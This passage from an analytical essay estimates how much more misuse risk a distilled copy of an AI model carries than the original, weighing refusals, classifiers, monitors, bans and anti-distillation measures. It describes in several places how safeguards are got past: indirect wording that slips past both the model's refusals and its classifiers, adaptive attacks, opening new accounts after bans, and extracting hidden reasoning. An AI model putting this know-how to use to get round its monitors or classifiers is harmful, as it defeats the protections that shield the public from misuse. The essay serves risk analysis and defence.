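| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern list and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each judge missed 59 actions, and 29 of those were the same. The pattern list was worse than either judge on its own, yet it missed only seven of the 59 that its partner judge missed. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

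n = ln P / ln g

where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate ones. The two judges in the table count as 1.3 layers, and the pattern list with a judge as 2.1. Both judges came from Anthropic, but pairing judges from different companies brought no clear advantage.

Yang also added a set of rules that cut the pattern list's misses by a fifth. The new rules stopped nothing that the rest of the stack had let through, because the judges already caught the actions these rules blocked. A developer who looked only at the list's misses would have thought the system had become safer.

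These results don't show that a list of patterns is the ideal layer to combine with a judge. The list missed 53% of actions from a field its writers had not prepared it for. Seven joint misses are too few to prove that the two layers fail independently, and Yang doesn't claim to have proved it. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the safeguards, and a fixed list is presumably easy to evade once an attacker knows what is on it.

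### A blind spot shared with the model

For a copy, the most important overlap is between the classifiers and the model's own refusals. Karne (2026) measured this overlap directly in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that asked for the same thing but stated the harm more or less openly. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the requests at least once in eight tries when the wording was blunt, and 340 when it was indirect.

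Seven classifiers, some reading only the text and some reading the model's activations, became worse at catching requests in the same cases where the model became more willing to answer. On the indirect versions of the requests, Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, caught 55% of those the model refused but only 26% of those it answered. Catching the refused requests added no protection, because the model would have stopped them anyway.

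The overlap looks larger when we count all three versions together. Across the 1,941 requests, the model answered about 22% and Qwen3Guard missed about 24%. If they had failed independently, roughly 100 requests would have passed both, but Karne's rates imply about 275. Among the indirect requests alone, the gap is much smaller, about 205 against 250. So most of the excess overlap comes from a difference between the versions, as in the invented example of plain and disguised requests.

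Karne attributes the overlap to the classifiers' shared reliance on explicit wording as a sign of harm. Qwen3Guard originally flagged 26% of the indirect requests that the model had answered. It flagged all of them when the researcher shifted its activations towards those of a blunt request, without changing the text. Combining classifiers helped little, since 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Blocking every request that either member of a pair flagged never did better than using the best single classifier at the same rate of false alarms.

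This is a latent condition in Reason's sense, and Karne repaired much of it. After training on harmful and harmless requests at every level of explicitness, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the requests that the model answered, up from 24%. But the result doesn't mean that classifiers in general duplicate refusals, because in Anthropic's own test, its classifiers stopped at least 94% of the disguised requests that had already got past the model.

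### An attacker looks for the holes

In Reason's model a hazard meets the slices wherever it happens to meet them. An attacker can try one spot after another. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing every layer, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A monitor that bans the attacker after five attempts would limit their overall chance of success to about 5%, provided they can't open another account. The miss rate for a single request doesn't capture this benefit. Some holes are fixed, so repeating a blocked request is useless. But the attacker can vary the request, and once they find a fixed hole, they can use it every time, as can anyone who hears about it.

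The miss rate also depends on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, and attacked them with automated searches that adapted to each safeguard. With its setting unchanged, one filter blocked every request from one kind of attack and none from another. A classifier did nearly all the useful blocking, so they also tested the other six safeguards without it.

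| Protection around the model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best of the six weaker safeguards, alone | 65% |
| All six, estimated from separate tests | 47% |
| All six, attacked as one system | 57% |
| Classifier alone | 3% |
| All seven, attacked as one system | 2% |

The 47% estimate counts only the harmful requests on which all six safeguards had failed when tested separately. It does not assume that the safeguards fail independently, but it was still too low. More than half of the predicted improvement over the best single safeguard disappeared when the attacker faced all six together. The seven-layer system performed about the same as its one good layer alone, and the gap between 3% and 2% could be chance.

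Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, doubt that anyone can calculate such risks properly yet. The usual method lists every possible harmful event, multiplies how often each happens by how much damage it does, and adds up the results:

R = Σᵢ fᵢcᵢ

They consider this impractical for systems built on language models, especially against attackers who adapt, because nobody can list all the events or reliably estimate their frequencies. They recommend strategies that don't need probabilities, including the use of several different kinds of filters. They also expect estimates to become more useful as data accumulate. Until then, a joint miss rate describes one system facing one kind of attacker, and a new attack can make it outdated.

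### Is failure random?

Researchers in systems safety, who study accidents as products of whole organisations and not only of faulty parts, have a more basic complaint. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe the Swiss-cheese model as an older one "in which failure is assumed to be random", and argue that risk depends on how a system's parts, people and incentives interact. They also criticise organisations that multiply small failure probabilities, get a tiny number and stop worrying, which they say gives "a false sense of control".

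Some accounts of the Swiss cheese model do treat failures as random. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on the use of the metaphor in health care, describes holes that "open and close at random" and line up by chance. Reason takes nearly the opposite view in his own article, where he describes mishaps as "far from being random" because the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is involved. Latent conditions explain why. If managers cut both the maintenance and training budgets, the resulting holes in two different slices have the same cause, so it is unsurprising when they line up.

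In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) defends the model against two earlier critics, Nancy Leveson and Sidney Dekker. He argues that major accidents happen because barriers were missing, usually for organisational reasons, and not because something wildly improbable occurred. He grants in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, "but this is not the fault of the model." Hopkins was writing for a volume in Reason's honour, so he was probably inclined to defend him, but he answers the charge of randomness well. The article in which Reason set out the slices and holes doesn't multiply any probabilities, and people who do so have added the assumption of independence themselves.

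The reply is weaker against another part of the objection. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on Leveson's work, point out that an accident can happen even when every component works as intended. In a mild example from Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a seven-layer system refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that none of the seven safeguards refused when tested alone. These refusals happened because the layers changed each other's inputs.

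Harm can also get through when no layer makes a mistake that single-request tests would detect. In the case of the invented people on dating apps, a classifier that passed each message judged it correctly on the information it had, so even a miss rate of zero on every standard test would not have stopped the deception.

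## How much more risk does the copy carry than the original?

When layers of defence fail together, the original is less safe than it looks, so the copy is less bad by comparison. To estimate the size of this effect we need a formula for residual risk, the harm that remains after all the protections have acted. For one type of harm over one year, it is

R = N × m × u × H

where N is the number of attempts to get harmful help, m is the chance that an attempt passes every layer, u is the chance that the help is good enough for the person's plan to succeed, and H is the average harm when it does. Dividing the copy's risk by the original's gives

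R_copy / R_orig = (N_copy / N_orig) × (m_copy / m_orig) × (u_copy / u_orig) × (H_copy / H_orig)

Nobody has good figures for N or H for any AI system, but the ratio depends only on how each compares between the copy and the original. If the same people try the same things with both systems, N and H cancel out.

In an invented example, the original's trained refusals miss 30% of harmful attempts, its classifiers miss 5% and its monitor misses 30%. The example treats the monitor for now as another filter that stops attempts before they do any harm. If the layers fail independently, 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0045 of attempts get through, or 45 in 10,000. The copy has no classifiers or monitor, and its weaker refusals miss 60% of attempts, so 6,000 in 10,000 get through.

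If both systems are equally able to help, the copy carries about 133 times the original's risk (0.6/0.0045). If the copy's help is only 0.4 times as likely to be enough as the original's, the ratio is about 53.

Most of the 133-fold increase in risk comes from the missing outer layers. Losing the classifiers multiplies the risk by 20 and losing the monitor multiplies it by 3.3, while the weaker refusals only double it. A copy that refused as reliably as the original would still carry 67 times the original's risk.

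### A weakness that defeats every layer

Suppose 2% of attempts use a disguise that no layer recognises, and the miss rates above apply to the other 98%. The original now lets through

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.024

and the copy lets through 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.6 ≈ 0.61.

| Harmful attempts that pass, out of 10,000 | Original | Copy | Ratio | Ratio if the copy is 0.4 times as able to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
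| Layers fail independently | 45 | 6,000 | 133 | 53 |
| 2% defeat every layer | 244 | 6,080 | 25 | 10 |

The copy's result hardly changes, because it was already letting most attempts through. The original now lets through more than five times as many, about four-fifths of them because of the shared weakness. The ratio of copy to original falls from 133 to 25 because the original was less safe than it looked. The absolute difference stays about the same, with the copy letting through 5,955 more attempts than the original in the first row and 5,836 more in the second.

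Simply multiplying miss rates therefore tends to exaggerate the ratio. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence between probabilities.

Tests of single layers still give a lower bound on the ratio. If the classifiers miss 5% of all attempts, the original as a whole can't miss more than 5%, however much its layers overlap. The ratio is therefore at least 0.6/0.05 = 12, or 4.8 with the weaker help.

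The original's developer can also repair a shared weakness. If the repair takes a month, the original lets through about 0.6% of attempts on average over the year. Nobody repairs the copy, so it again carries about 99 times the original's risk, or 39 times with the weaker help.

### Bans and repeated tries

A monitor often acts on the user and not on the answer. Suppose it never blocks anything but bans a user with probability 0.7 after each failed try. Each try has a 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 chance of passing the refusals and classifiers. To get another try, the user has to fail and also escape the ban, which happens with probability 0.985 × 0.3 = 0.2955. The chance of ever succeeding is

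0.015 × (1 + 0.2955 + 0.2955² + …) = 0.015 / (1 − 0.2955) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%. The average user gets only 1.4 tries.

If each try at the copy has a 0.4 chance of failing, at least one of five tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Per user, the copy is about 46 times as likely as the original to give harmful help. If the copy is 0.4 times as able as the original, it is about 19 times as likely to give harmful help that suffices.

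The weakest point of this calculation is its assumption that a banned user can't come back. Alibaba and the operator in the chikungunya case both came back soon after Anthropic banned them. With ten accounts, a user of the original would succeed 19% of the time, and the copy would be only five times as likely to help. With 50 accounts, the user would succeed 66% of the time, and the copy would be only 1.5 times as likely to help.

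The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If repeating a request never helped, the original would help 1.5% of users and the copy 60%, a ratio of 40. Real users can reword their requests, so the true ratio is probably between 40 and the calculated one. Users also learn from failed attempts, and the copy never stops them from doing so.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) treats a ban as a delay rather than a permanent stop. It describes how a developer could pay testers to attack its system. The testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

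The developer then adjusts an estimate of how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent. If Q is the number of requests a person makes per day and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards for r requests, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The safeguards leave the person's chance of success the same but make them work longer for it, so they protect only when the person gives up.

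Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harmful project takes 20 days with an unguarded model. The original's safeguards add 60 days and the copy's refusals add two. If the share of people willing to spend at least t days is e^(−t/30), then 7% persist with the original and 48% with the copy. The ratio is

e^((60 − 2)/30) ≈ 6.9

The ratio depends steeply on how much time people are willing to spend. It is about 330 if they are willing to spend ten days on average instead of 30, and 1.8 if they are willing to spend 100. Safeguards of this kind mostly stop casual misuse, so a copy without them mostly adds casual misusers. The original's safeguards don't stop a patient, well-funded group, because they delay it by less time than it is willing to spend.

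### Which inputs matter most

In the simple product, doubling any one input doubles or halves the ratio, so the inputs we know least about matter most. A shared weakness changes this. The next table starts from the case where the copy is 0.4 times as able to help as the original and varies one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Ratio if layers are independent (start: 53) | Ratio with the shared weakness (start: 10) |
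|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original's refusals, miss rate | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 160 to 27 | 11 to 8.4 |
| Original's classifiers, miss rate | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.2 | 267 to 13 | 12 to 6.5 |
| Original's monitor, miss rate | 0.3 | 0.1 to 1 | 160 to 16 | 11 to 7.0 |
| Copy's refusals, miss rate | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 27 to 80 | 5.1 to 15 |
| Copy's ability to help, relative to the original | 0.4 | 0.1 to 1 | 13 to 133 | 2.5 to 25 |
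| Attempts that defeat every layer | 2% | 0.5% to 4% | – | 25 to 5.6 |

If the layers are independent, the classifiers' miss rate has the largest effect, partly because it has the widest range. If the layers share a weakness, the original's separate layers hardly matter. Cutting the classifiers' miss rate from 0.05 to 0.01 then makes the original only 14% safer, because the disguised 2% still get through. The copy's ability and the size of the shared weakness matter much more.

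The table leaves out the number of attempts, which may be the least certain input. People whom the original bans or refuses may move to the copy. If the copy attracts five times as many attempts, every ratio in the table becomes five times as large. But a large model is expensive to run privately, which could keep the number down.

Experts also find quantities like this hard to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change a ransomware scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far apart the estimates can be.

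### Measured values in place of invented ones

The evidence is best for the classifiers. Losing them multiplies the number of requests that get through by one divided by the share they miss, counting only requests the model would answer. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers cut the share of disguised requests that got through from 86% to under 5%, so losing them would multiply the number by at least 17. For the classifier in Karne's experiment, the factor would be 1.3 before retraining and about 9 afterwards. The invented factor of 20 is therefore near the top of the measured range, though Sharma and colleagues' figure is only a lower limit.

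For refusals, the invented doubling looks reasonable on plain requests. On HarmBench, compliance rose by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3 in Budathoki and colleagues' chat-template students, although that compares each student with its earlier version, not its teacher. On disguised requests, there is little room for an increase if the original already lets through 86%, because even a copy that refused nothing would let through only 1.2 times as many.

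Nobody has published a miss rate for a monitor, or the share of attempts that defeat a deployed system's refusals, classifiers and monitor together. Anthropic reports accounts it banned and cases it investigated, but it can't count misuse it never noticed. The overlap between Yang's two judges at least shows that a shared weakness of a few per cent is realistic.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of the copy's ability. In one field of dangerous chemistry, open models trained on a guarded model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap between their earlier ability and an unrestricted frontier model's. The share grew with the frontier model's ability and the amount of training data.

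Recovering 40% of a gap doesn't make a copy 0.4 times as able, because the student had some ability to begin with. If the student was already s times as able as the frontier model, afterwards it is

s + 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.6s

times as able. A student that started at half the frontier model's level would end at 0.7. The invented 0.4 is right only for a student that started with nothing. Tests of finished models don't settle the matter, since Kimi K3's hacking results range from zero to about 0.6 of the strongest American models', depending on the test.

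For disguised requests, combining the measured values puts the copy's risk at no less than 7 times the original's if the copy keeps the model's refusals and is 0.4 times as capable, and at least 14 times if it has no refusals and is 0.7 times as capable. These figures leave out the monitor and combine results from different models, so they show only that the ratio could plausibly be around ten without relying on invented miss rates.

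### When the copy adds little risk

With the invented miss rates, the copy would have to be less than 1% as able as the original to be equally safe, or less than 4% with the shared weakness. In long tasks, a modest difference in skill at each step can produce a gap that large. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, and the original completes each with probability 0.95 and the copy with probability 0.8. The original then completes 19% of attacks and the copy 0.08%. The copy is about 0.4% as able, so even though it lets through 133 times as many attempts, it carries about half the original's risk. The same copy could be nearly as good as the original at writing a scam email, so a single ratio for "misuse" hides large differences between tasks.

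A copy can also be safe because its developer runs it behind new protections. If these include classifiers and a monitor as good as the original's, the copy lets through 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.009 of attempts. This is twice the original's rate, but if the copy is 0.4 times as able, its risk is 0.8 times the original's. If people can also download the weights, and just a tenth of attempts go to unguarded downloads, the copy's risk rises to 6 times the original's.

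In the third case, equally good help is already freely available. The ratio compares the copy only with the original, but someone who wants to cause harm can choose among many tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a release's *marginal risk* as the risk it adds to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Suppose 1,000 people want help with a harmful project, and each uses the best tool they can get. These numbers are invented too. The original helps 2.1% of them, and its help is enough half the time, so 11 people succeed. The copy helps 99%, and its help is enough a fifth of the time, so 198 succeed. Compared with the original alone, the copy adds 187 successes. But suppose an older open model is as willing to answer as the copy, and its help is enough 15% of the time. Without the copy, people would have used the older model and 148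 would have succeeded, so the copy adds only 50. If the older model were as good as the copy, the copy would add no successes, even though it would carry 19 times the original's risk.

OpenAI used this kind of comparison when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", the change relative to existing technology, because it could do little after releasing the weights. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. A copy with the same score would have added little on that measure.

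Judging each model only by the risk it adds to those already available can overlook a growing total risk, especially with copies. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. If ten releases each raise the total risk by 10%, it ends up 2.6 times as high. Some of the open models already available may be copies, so each copy makes the next one appear to add less risk.

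Developers also rarely make this comparison properly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

### Published models of AI misuse

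Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) give the closest published counterpart to the ratio in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They estimate the yearly harm from hacking with a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, under different ways of releasing it. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, which is the same structure as the formula for R. They then multiply this product by an "exposure scalar", set at 1 for public access through an API.

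| Release of the same model | Exposure scalar | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.0 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1.0 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |

By this estimate, open weights cause about 3.5 times as much harm as a filtered API and about 420 times as much as access limited to vetted users. The 3.5 is far below the invented 133, mainly because Anterola and colleagues assume that filters prevent only 40 to 55% of the harm. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that filters prevent more, though real attackers can adapt to a filter. If a copy were only 40% as capable as the model in the table, the ratio of 3.5 would fall to 1.4.

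Anterola and colleagues also vary the scalars for vetted access by attacker, assuming that identity checks exclude nearly all low-skilled criminals but few state hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. Their scalars imply that open weights carry 2,000 times the risk of vetted access from the least skilled attackers and 22 times the risk from states. An original with strict vetting therefore has a much smaller advantage against the attackers who could do the most damage.

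They break the scalar down as

s = A × C × T × D + L

where A is the attackers' access to the model, C is how much of its capability they retain, T is how much they can use it, D is the chance that they go undetected and L is leakage. C resembles the copy's relative ability in the invented case. L is added to the product instead of multiplied into it, so like the shared weakness it sets a floor that better layers can't lower.

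Anterola and colleagues call the scalars uncited priors, so their table, like the invented case, is not a measurement. To replace these priors, they would need data on how often identity checks accept impostors, how often attackers get past refusals and monitoring, and how often accounts and weights are stolen. The dollar totals are also uncertain because they rest on an estimate of current cybercrime damage, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. All four totals are proportional to that estimate, so changing it doesn't affect the ratios between them.

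Their estimate leaves out the help AI gives to defenders. They calculate that if defenders used AI to cancel three-quarters of the added harm from the most common attacks, such as phishing, the public-API total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. A copy without classifiers might also help defenders more than the original does, and the ratio of harms excludes that benefit.

Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks from four factors: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per attack. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so they describe an unguarded copy better than a protected original. AI raised the expected harm in seven of the nine models, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions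 on the exact numbers.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much AI could raise the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and developers added no further protections, the chance would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end is no higher than the central estimate without AI. In the model, about 11 times as many people can engineer a virus in this scenario, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly able people are less likely to try than the specialists who could already do it.

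Forecasters also expect harm to grow more slowly than the help AI provides. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold AI boost to laboratory skill with only twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak. In the formula for R, harm is proportional to help, so the formula may overstate how much a copy's ability matters for this kind of harm.

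An earlier survey of 46 experts, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked about safeguards directly. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, it fell back to 0.4% if companies kept the weights closed and protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

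Without these measures, total risk is therefore about three times as high, but the risk added by AI is 9.5 times as high, rising from 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points. A copy wouldn't remove all of that protection, because DNA suppliers would screen orders regardless of which model the customer had used.

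## Which lost layers can be put back, and by whom?

Most of the copy's extra risk comes from layers that someone could rebuild. The copy's developer can train new refusals into the weights, and whoever hosts the copy can run classifiers and a monitor around it. The original's developer can't do either, because it doesn't control the copy's weights or the servers that run them. It can, however, make the next copy harder to produce.

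### New refusals for the copy

A developer who wants a copy to refuse again doesn't need the original's help. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, describe a method that uses the model as its own teacher. They steer its activations as König and colleagues did, but towards refusal, along a direction estimated from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. The steered teacher refuses almost everything, including harmless requests. A student that imitated this teacher in full would be useless, so Li and colleagues look for the few tokens that matter most to refusing. At the first five to seven positions of the teacher's refusals, they score each token v by

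Δ(v) = ln [p_teacher(v) / p_model(v)]

and keep the 50 tokens that most often rank near the top. The student, which starts as the unsteered model, then writes its own responses to just 100 harmful prompts, and training reduces

L = Σᵥ p_student(v) ln [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

where the sum runs over those 50 tokens only. Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary is supposed to protect the model's other skills.

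When Li and colleagues looked only at the first position, they found opening words such as "Sorry". When they looked at seven positions, they also found words that help explain the refusal, such as "illegal" and "harmful". These additional words should make the refusal less dependent on its first word.

The table compares SafeSteer with BFPO, an older method that trains on preferences between answers and needs a far larger dataset. Compliance is the average share of harmful requests the model answered across seven tests, and ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics and coding.

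| Model | Compliance before | After SafeSteer | After BFPO | Ability before | After SafeSteer | After BFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 1.14% | 71.7 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 3.75% | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 5.34% | 63.6 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 2.49% | 63.6 | 63.2 | 63.0 |

SafeSteer worked well on the Qwen models but did little for the Llama models. It reduced ability only slightly in all of them. The seven Qwen2.5 scores in the paper average 1.6%, not 1.48%, but the difference is unimportant.

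The bigger problem is that all four models already refused nearly everything. A damaged copy might comply with 40% of harmful requests, as one of Budathoki and colleagues' students did, and Li and colleagues didn't test a model that damaged. Their method also assumes that the model can already refuse. Adding the old refusal direction back into Budathoki and colleagues' students reduced their compliance, which gives some reason for optimism. But Li and colleagues tested no model above 10 billion weights, and commercial copies can be much larger.

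Safety training can also weaken a model's refusals. Training Llama-3-8B on a simple mixture of helpfulness and safety preferences raised its compliance from 3.75% to 15.76%. In one failed variant of SafeSteer, the chosen tokens were mostly paragraph breaks, and Llama-3-8B's compliance on one test rose from 1% to 75%. A developer who repairs a copy's refusals therefore has to retest them.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) proposes a repair that fits a copy's situation more closely, because it starts from a model whose safety has already broken down. It uses two teachers. One is the model as it was before the damage, and the other is the damaged model itself. For each token of a training example, the student's target is

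p_target(v) = p_before(v) if the prompt is harmful, and p_damaged(v) if it is an ordinary task.

With this method, a copy would learn refusals from the student as it was before the copying, while keeping the skills it gained from the original. The developer would need to have kept that earlier version, and it would need to have refused well. Both conditions are easy to meet for a company that builds on its own base models.

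All of this looks cheap compared with collecting millions of exchanges. Users of the developer's own service can't remove the new refusals, but they can still try to get around them.

### What a host can add

A host can put back the system prompt by adding some tokens to each request. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit can vary widely between copies. When they used a safety prompt instead of steering, average compliance on the same seven tests fell from 3.75% to 0.69% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 4.59% to 4.46% for Qwen2.5-7B.

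Classifiers are the more valuable layer to restore, and a host can download one, such as Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard 4, instead of building it. The best evidence on how often such a classifier fails is Karne's experiment, where Qwen3Guard missed 76% of the harmful requests that the model had answered, and 11% after Karne retrained it. At these rates, the invented copy, which let through 6,000 of 10,000 harmful attempts without a classifier, would let through 4,560 with the downloaded version and 660 with the retrained one. A host who installs the classifier without retraining it therefore restores only a small part of the layer.

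These rates were measured on one set of requests and one protected model. The classifier's task would be easier if the copy answered more blunt requests, and harder if attackers adapted.

Running a classifier also costs computing time. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights, more than any of the models whose answers Li and colleagues used it to judge. A host can save most of this cost with a probe in front of the classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage can afford many false alarms, because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal. With Cunningham and colleagues' figures for the two stages and for the share of traffic passed on, the average is

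377,000 + 0.055 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 440 million

operations per token, about 5.5% of what the classifier would need if it read everything. The probe reads the model's activations, so this option is open to a host that runs the weights but not to a company that resells someone else's service.

To monitor use, a host must store records and have people investigate them, and customers who chose the copy for privacy may object to this. Users can't switch off a host's classifier or monitor, but they can take their requests to another host.

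Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out every outside layer and can also remove the trained refusals.

### Making copies harder to produce

The fall of 90 to 99% that Anthropic reported in October refers to reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the statement that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before. The number of final answers that copiers collect, including refusals, may have fallen by much less.

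*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic now restricts access to its models' reasoning and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. The classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

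Anthropic also tested how much full reasoning helps a copier. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and a student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. A copier who gets only summaries still ends up with a capable coding model, though a weaker one. Anthropic doesn't give the student's score before training, so we can't work out what share of the gain the summaries preserved.

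Even a 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left about 15 million, more than MiniMax's total in Anthropic's February report. A 99% cut would have left 1.5 million, ten times DeepSeek's total in that report. These comparisons assume that exchanges fall as steeply as reasoning tokens, which favours the defence. Anthropic calls its evidence early and can count only the copying it detects.

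OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a similar operation that tried to obtain its models' protected reasoning. The earliest activity was in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models' interactions but did not break OpenAI's encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

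In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out a layered defence of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If real attempts succeeded at those rates, a million of them would extract reasoning 2,000 times instead of 540,000. But the test used attacks that OpenAI chose, and copiers will look for others.

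OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries and final answers, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. Hiding the reasoning should therefore make future copies worse at hacking, which gives this defence a safety purpose as well as a commercial one. The same report puts OpenAI's bans at thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, which suggests that the copiers keep coming back.

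All these measures act before or during the copying. They can reduce the number of copies, delay them, or lower their ability to help (u in the formula for residual risk). They don't change m, the chance that a harmful attempt gets past a copy's protections, for copies that already exist. If Anthropic stopped all copying of Claude tomorrow, a model trained on last summer's exchanges would still answer the same requests it answers today.

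Copiers can also switch to a different teacher model. If a copier takes a third of its data from each of three companies and one company cuts its share by 99%, the total falls by only 33%, and the copier may be able to make up the loss from the other two. Anthropic makes this point when it urges other developers, platforms and hosts to build defences too.

### Spoiling the answers

Instead of withholding text, the original's developer can change it so that students learn less from it. The best-studied method is antidistillation sampling, in which the teacher favours tokens that are likely to make a student worse. In simplified form, it replaces the teacher's probability p(v) for each token with

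p_new(v) = p(v) e^(λg(v)) / Z

where g(v) estimates how much training on that token would increase a student's errors, λ sets the strength, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 0 the teacher answers normally. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, put the price at roughly a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy on school maths problems for a 40% drop in the student's. Few paying customers would accept that.

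Even this protection works only if the copier is careless. Libon and colleagues found that simple processing of the collected text, without further requests to the teacher, raised the student's accuracy significantly above the published result. They argue that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies how many requests the copier can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the service lets it send and see. Allouah, Koyejo and Haghifam (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, also found that students which adapt to a defence recover much more ability than the usual tests suggest, and conclude that "strong distillation remains difficult to stop."

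Other defences have held up better against particular countermeasures. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested a training method that gives more weight to the informative steps in a teacher's reasoning. This method hurt the student more than ordinary training did when the reasoning had been rewritten. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changed the style of the teacher's reasoning, and the students still did badly after a program paraphrased it. Surviving one countermeasure doesn't show that a defence would hold up against a company with plenty of money and engineers.

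These experiments mostly measured performance in mathematics. A student trained on spoiled text might also lose more of its refusals than one trained on clean text. The defence would then produce a less capable copy with weaker protections, which could raise or lower the overall risk.

### Could the original teach its copies to be safe?

The opposite approach is to put safe behaviour into the answers so that the copy learns it. Ordinary refusals are poorly suited to this because copiers can delete them. Broad traits are more promising because a copy can pick them up from harmless answers.

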